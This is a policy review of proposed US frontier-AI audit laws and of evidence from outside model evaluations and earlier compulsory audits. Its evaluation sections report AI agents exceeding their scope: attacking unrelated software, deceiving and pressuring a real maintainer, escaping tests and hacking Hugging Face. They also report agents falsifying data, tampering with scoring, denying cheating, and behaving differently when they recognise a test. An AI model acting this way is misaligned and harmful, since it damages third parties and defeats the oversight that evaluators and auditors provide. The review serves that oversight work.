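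The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make cooperation a condition of release, but it sets no standard that a model must meet. A company that handed over everything could release its model even if the results were worrying. The bill would also let the Department of Energy demand source code from the start, whereas EU authorities may demand the source code of a high-risk system only after other methods have failed.

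Another bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Opponents blocked the bill in September 2026. Forty-five days is much longer than the week or less that two outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about as long as the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. It would still be too short for an investigation that takes months, so the rule for work unfinished at the deadline would matter as much as the number of days.

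The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem in its review of another plan, which would require developers to submit models to CAISI before release. The plan would not let CAISI block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

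Senators have discussed giving the government the power to block a release, which would remove that escape. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks led by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would place a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could also ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

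The negotiators have published no text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The talks had stalled by late September, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. In October the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

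Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes a simpler House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors presented it after OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment. A shutdown power can limit the damage from a dangerous model, but officials need a separate way to find out that the model is dangerous.

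### Who should set the standards and choose the examiners

Supporters of compulsory audits disagree most about how much to leave to private bodies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent market for audits exists yet, so the government must do them first and hand the work over gradually, if at all. The group's more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have officials examine developers themselves and accredit private verifiers to assist. Developers could choose some of their verifiers, but in the final phase the government would also assign one for each type of risk. An assigned verifier has less reason to please the developer because the developer cannot decide whether to rehire it. A coalition letter in September also demanded that the government set the standards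 for AI companies.

The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that it thinks a government team might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can keep enough specialists. Both approaches would need many of the same people, so a government that could not recruit them might also struggle to judge whether an IVO's plan was good.

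Anthropic drafted a confidential bill, published by Politico in October 2026, that leaves more to private evaluators than the FRONTIER Act does. Evaluators would not need a government licence, and officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. An evaluator that approved an unsafe model would have no licence to lose and would risk mainly its reputation. Requiring officials to persuade a court first would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it could delay a response in an emergency, when the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act at once.

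OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. It had already accepted yearly audits in Illinois, so a federal compliance audit would add little to its work. A single national rule could also spare it different audits in other states. Accepting an IVO's adequacy assessment would be a larger concession.

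The bill also won over several critics of the earlier draft. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called that draft "net-negative as written", described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI, praised the bill's auditing provisions and narrower override of state law but asked for further improvements. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was more reserved, calling the bill "meaningfully better" than a draft that many people had disliked.

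### What would happen to state audits

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new catastrophic-risk obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. But Illinois could argue that an obligation it enacted in 2026 is not "new," and a court would have to decide how much weight to give the sponsors' summary.

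States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, and protect children from it. New York City could therefore probably keep requiring bias audits of hiring software. California's AB 2013, the law that xAI is challenging, would probably stay in force too, because it requires summaries of training data for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the earlier draft would have overridden AB 2013, ArcaMax reported.

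For the companies it covers, the federal bill would in most respects require a stronger audit than Illinois does. Auditors would have clearer access to staff and systems, and the largest developers would also face an adequacy assessment. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law, but they could not raise the standard if federal officials set it too low. Unlike the three-year ban in the earlier draft, the bill's override of state law would have no end date.

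The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal audits. It sets no separate start date for the override, which would presumably apply at once, but developers would have up to a year to hire their first federal compliance auditors. If the bill became law in July 2027, the Illinois audits due to start in January 2028 might never happen, and the federal audits might not begin until July 2028.

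The override would also restrict what other states could try. New York legislators have bills on independent verification, and news reports in December 2026 described a California bill that would station auditors inside AI companies. These auditors could follow a model through training and internal use, as in the third assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, instead of reconstructing events from records a year later. The FRONTIER Act would prevent California from requiring this for catastrophic risks, because its override expressly covers state rules that make developers give outsiders access to their models, code or training data. New York would have more freedom to act if it made verification voluntary and offered companies some benefit in return, since the override applies only to obligations.

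## Do outside examiners find dangers that companies miss?

In 2025 and 2026, outside examiners reported several dangerous behaviours that developers had missed or underrated. But OpenAI acted on its own tests when it delayed one model in 2026 and cancelled another. Nearly all the outside work consists of model evaluations rather than audits, so it is much better evidence of what outsiders can learn by testing a model than of what they would find in a company's records.

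### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after several outside organisations had tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, summarises their results. The table also includes one comparison that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published later.

| Tester | What it tested | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model |
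|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks on uninvolved outsiders during simulated hacking exercises | 60 of 499 runs | A lower rate |
| Apollo Research | Falsifying data in a simulated research job | 17 of 10,000 runs | 36 of 100 runs |
| Irregular, a security company | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges | 34 of 226 challenges |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Questions about human pathogens | 65.9% correct | 66.5% correct |

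AISI's result was the most awkward for OpenAI. AISI gave Astra difficult exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked unrelated software projects in 12 per cent of runs. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs (0.4 per cent).

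OpenAI's own tests had found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published 25 days after the release, reported that Astra attacked more often in these simulations than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI compared the models on a broad set of tests and more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, while AISI built its test around one kind of recent incident. But someone who read only OpenAI's overall conclusion would not have expected Astra to attack more often.

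SecureBio mostly confirmed what OpenAI already believed. In SecureBio's test, Astra scored 57.8 per cent on a set of virology questions, close to the 55.8 per cent that OpenAI measured with questions from the same organisation.

OpenAI's staff found more hacking ability in Astra than the outsiders did. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts watched the model break through the protections of a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI had let it work on the browser for about 41 hours, with web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. An outsider with less time or computing power can easily underestimate a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* still concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

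OpenAI had these results when it released Astra. It added monitoring for harmful actions by the model, but it attributes those safeguards to its own experience using Astra internally.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI's most alarming finding came from a model already in use. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 by invitation to organisations doing defensive security work. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks in a total of 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off.

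AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. They occurred in 9 of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic already knew that its models could attack real systems during tests. It had disclosed three such cases on 30 July, five days before AISI published. AISI's case also involved deceiving strangers, and AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive real people. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The finding came too late to affect the decision to supply Mythos 5 to its first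 customers.

### American examiners

In 2025 CAISI, the US counterpart of AISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), its engineers at first believed that nobody could exploit the flaws. CAISI showed that an attacker could, in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The product was already on the market, so the finding did not delay its release.

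METR has looked beyond individual releases to how AI agents behave inside companies. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide or misrepresent what it had done. METR collected the cases for an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside human control. Testing a finished product would not show whether a company's own computers and supervision make such deployments possible.

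### Comparing rivals on the same test

A company can test its own models thoroughly and still not know how they compare with a competitor's. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that puts models from many developers through the same tests. One test measures how often an AI agent cheats, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was still using.

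The cheating test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are some of the 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with the figures for Claude and Grok from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
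| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large to be due to chance, and a business choosing an agent could act on it. But the difference between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent could easily disappear with another 25 scenarios. OpenAI, whose models did best, has also worked with Gray Swan on security tests. An audit report would have to disclose that kind of tie, though it doesn't show that the ranking is biased. All the models in the table were already on the market, so the results could influence buyers but not the original release decisions.

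Cheating rates also depend on who decides that a run counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. He instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. Asking the model is not a reliable check either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models AISI tested on hacking tasks in July 2026 cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

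Cheating also distorts tests of ability, since an agent that looks up the solution seems more skilled than it is. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found such cases in its own past evaluations and urged other evaluators to check their transcripts. People confirmed each case, but NIST acknowledged that it may have missed some.

### The model that OpenAI stopped itself

OpenAI has twice held back a model in response to its own tests. In August 2026, before any outside results on GPT-6 Astra were public, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It released Astra about four weeks later.

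OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison, which suggests that the delay was worthwhile.

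This is the best evidence that a company can police itself. OpenAI gave up a launch because of a fault that no outsider had publicly reported in that model. AISI had found a similar problem with scope in GPT-6 Astra, which may have helped, but OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and made the decision.

However, OpenAI made this decision voluntarily. It set the bar itself and could have lowered it without breaking any of the audit laws described earlier. It confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Outsiders also cannot tell from one good decision how often other companies saw similar results and released the model anyway. To count those cases, they would need access to the test records.

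### How many clean runs are enough?

A test that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was large enough. Suppose the imaginary company Marlow hires testers who give its chatbot 300 tasks and see no failure. If the chatbot really fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

Statisticians set the chance of *n* clean runs at 5 per cent and solve for the failure rate, *p*. This gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, which is very close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. After 300 clean runs, the testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the chatbot fails less than once in 100 uses, but they can't rule out one failure in every 200.

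| True failure rate | Chance that 300 runs show no failure | Clean runs needed to exclude this rate with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | About 300 |
| 1 in 200 | 22% | About 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | About 30,000 |

In Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A tester who had stopped at 300 runs would have had about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no falsified data. Apollo also did 20,000 runs with instructions that explained the harm false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. That puts the rate for this task with this warning below about 1 in 6,700. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day, it could still falsify data in up to about 150 of them.

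The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, but neither is guaranteed. During AISI's test of Mythos 5, one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents who rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Thousands of clean runs with a single agent may therefore be poor evidence of how a team will behave.

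Developers have an advantage in finding dangers because they can draw on their own traffic. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with Astra, and its monitoring software flagged 34 serious problems, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Few outsiders could have collected that many realistic tasks, but an auditor with suitable access could check how OpenAI chose them and whether the monitoring software missed anything.

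### Models that recognise a test

Even a huge number of test runs can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a likely test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by checking the model's written reasoning for signs of it, such as a remark that the scenario seems artificial.

Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Because of these remarks, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

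The effect can be large. Suppose Marlow's chatbot would sabotage 2 per cent of real tasks, but never does so when it detects a test. If it detects half of the tests, the testers will measure a sabotage rate of 1 per cent. If it detects 95 per cent of them, they will measure 0.1 per cent, and 300 test runs will probably show no sabotage, even though the chatbot is equally dangerous in both cases.

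OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness in its replay of past tasks by excluding every task in which either model mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious problems than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the whole improvement, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's exercises might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be hurt, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, AISI noted that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they attacked.

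The same doubt applied to Mythos 5, because AISI could not tell when the model had understood that its actions were real. AISI replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This weakens the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought it was playing a game, and it suggests that asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they behave better or are only better at recognising the scenario.

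### From test scores to real harm

The 36 experts whom SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1 per cent on its virology questions, less than half of Astra's score. But this was a written test, and laboratory work also depends on manual skill, equipment and patience, so the scores do not show that a beginner with a chatbot could outperform a virologist in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

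The trial is good evidence that exam scores can exaggerate the danger, but it doesn't show that current models are safe. The models it tested were more than a year older than Astra, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. Its participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same advice. A trial like this takes far longer than the days that outside testers usually get before a release, so the best evidence about real harm will tend to be about models that have already been replaced.

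Tests can match reality more closely for hacking, because they can use the same kind of software an attacker would face. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated corporate network with no deliberately built-in weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical fault stopped its twelfth attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI ran these tests with the usual safeguards off and published the result on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

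### Damage done by the tests

Some of the best-documented harmful acts by AI models in 2026 happened during testing. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* notes that a private security tester did too.

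Outside examiners caused some of these incidents. Anthropic traced four of them to tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. AISI deliberately gave its tests internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July, through general network monitoring. AISI then stopped the tests within an hour.

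A law that requires more outside testing would create more of these situations, because testers often switch off a model's safeguards. It would therefore make sense for the law to set safety rules for auditors as well as developers. AISI's reforms are a reasonable starting point. It now requires a specific justification for internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved as intended. These checks matter because some of its July instructions had wrongly led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task.

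Testers can avoid the danger almost entirely by simulating the outside world. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, another AI model generated the response to everything Astra did, so no real person could be harmed. But Astra detected flaws in the simulation, which made its behaviour harder to interpret. Isolating a model more thoroughly from the real world may make it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested.

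## What happened when independent audits were made compulsory?

Governments have required independent audits in several industries, and the results have depended heavily on who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Employers in New York City could largely decide for themselves whether the audit law covered them, and very few published an audit. Auditors of the EU's largest online platforms reported many breaches but mostly avoided judging the platforms' algorithms. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories routinely understated pollution until researchers changed how the auditors were chosen and paid.

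### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor review it every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

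The auditor calculates how often the tool favours each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's (0.4 / 0.5) gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, though it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

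For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits posted by 391 employers in late 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses.

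The law's definition of a covered tool largely explains these numbers. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks score job applicants with the same program. The first needs an audit because it bases 60 per cent of its decision on the score, but the second doesn't, because it bases 45 per cent on the score and 55 per cent on an interview. Nobody outside the second bank can see those percentages, and the bank doesn't have to check its reading of the law with anyone.

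Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer that has posted no audit may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers needed an audit, so the 18 audits can't be read as a compliance rate of 5 per cent.

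Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for one continuous violation, which is at most $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

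The Illinois law on frontier AI leaves less room for this kind of interpretation, because it defines covered developers by computing power and revenue. But outsiders can't see how much computing power a company has used either, so someone with access to the records still has to check the figure.

### What the New York audits left out

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 published reports. The law allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit containing little or none of its own data. Auditors may also use invented data when real data are scarce. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so the audit could not measure how the tool treats people.

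In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, which can greatly change the results. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the impact ratio is 0.9. It also rejects 30 people who did not state their sex. If all 30 were women, the women's rate would be 45 out of 130, or about 0.35, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. Under extreme assumptions of this kind, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the share would be 28 per cent. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

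The city did little to catch such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also made test calls to the city's hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department.

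The department had mostly waited for complaints, but a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision, let alone that the software needed an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to create a process for finding violations beyond complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that violations were widespread. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

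Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner who has more money, more staff and a data analysis division, and who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Connecticut's legislators drew on the New York law for their own rules on hiring tools, but chose to require notices instead of bias audits. The Connecticut rules take effect in October 2027.

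### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's coverage problem because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must undergo an independent audit every year at its own expense. The auditor gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on each legal obligation, as Google (2025) explains in its response to its own audit.

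The first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, published in late 2024, covered 19 services and 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* notes that many of the firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

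Auditors found failures at almost all of the platforms that hired them. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact, reports that every audit in the first round except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the second round, 19 of 21 platforms received a negative opinion. Because one failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative, these totals don't show how serious the failures were.

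The act's most important obligations require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Auditors were much more lenient on these obligations. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that only X, formerly Twitter, received negative opinions on them in the first round. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risk and seldom checked whether its conclusions were right.

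Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, traces part of the problem to the contracts. EY's agreement with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY checked Facebook against Meta's own definitions of vague words in the act, such as "promptly". EY, KPMG and Deloitte also wrote that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms, which decide what hundreds of millions of people see.

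Compulsory audits can miss violations of the rules they cover. One such rule bans platforms from targeting advertising at users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook's auditors judged this by the age the user had stated. A twelve-year-old who claimed to be 25 would count as an adult, and the auditors would find nothing wrong. YouTube's auditors wrote that its system sorted adults from minors with reasonable accuracy but published no accuracy figures.

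The same comparison suggests that an auditor's candour can hurt its client. TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not establish whether users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the audit period, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube received a positive one from auditors who made a confident claim without supporting statistics. This could easily lead platforms to choose less candid auditors.

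X replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, which had found that X failed to analyse how its content recommendations and advertising affected systemic risks. X refused to make the changes FTI recommended and hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold a conclusion on any obligation the Commission is already investigating. X was under investigation for its handling of systemic risk, so BDO gave no opinion on the matters FTI had criticised. In the first round, EY had likewise given no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook. The advice protects auditors from contradicting the Commission later, but it means they give no conclusion on the obligations that officials suspect a company of breaching.

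Even the weak reports made some useful facts public. For example, Facebook's penalties for users who repeatedly post illegal content start at seven infringements in a year, with a 24-hour block. A regulator can challenge such a threshold once it is public. The Commission can also act without an auditor's help, as it did in December 2025 when it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

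### The Gujarat experiment

New York and the EU both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that tested how much this matters. The researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of a group of similar companies and measured pollution independently.

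Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to hire environmental auditors since the 1990s. The auditors measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The state certified them and limited how many years in a row they could audit the same factory, but a factory could still replace an auditor who reported high pollution with a more lenient one.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 factories. About half kept the existing system, and the rest had their audits under new rules:

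| | Existing system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Who checked the readings | No routine check | A second team, which repeated a random 20% of them |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors, in the second year |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

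Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the pollution standard. Some of them also audited factories in the comparison group, where they kept understating pollution. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, because these auditors knew how to take an accurate reading.

The factories responded by polluting less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the factories varied. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move a factory from the middle of the distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because Gujarat's regulator could close a factory for serious violations.

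The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to re-check than AI safety. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney, but two competent experts may honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The method transfers best to the factual parts of an AI audit, such as test results, access logs and which model version staff tested.

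Limited re-checks can deter cheating. Suppose an auditor of the imaginary company Marlow reports 200 test results and has falsified ten of them. A second team repeats 40 results chosen at random. If repeating a false result always exposes it, the auditor has about a 90 per cent chance of being caught.

### A certificate for fraudulent breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation. TÜV was PIP's notified body, the same kind of outside assessor that the EU's AI Act will require for some biometric systems. TÜV reviewed PIP's design documents and inspected its quality system regularly for more than a decade.

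PIP had filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone that regulators had never approved for medical use. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. The fraud ended in March 2010, when French officials inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, and the company's founder later went to prison.

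TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the company's business records. It had to act only if it had evidence that a product might break the rules. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made, but under this ruling TÜV did not have to check them without such evidence. A French appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud came to light.

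The EU has since required surprise visits to manufacturers of higher-risk medical devices at least once every five years. An AI auditor who announces every visit and reads only what the company prepares would be as easy to deceive as TÜV was. Marlow could show such an auditor a well-behaved version of its chatbot and release another. Marlow's logs of computing use would be the equivalent of PIP's purchase records, and might reveal a training run that the company had not mentioned.

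### Financial auditors after 2002

When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about $25 million a year from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but independent board members now choose them. The act bans auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, and requires them to change the partner in charge of each audit every five years.

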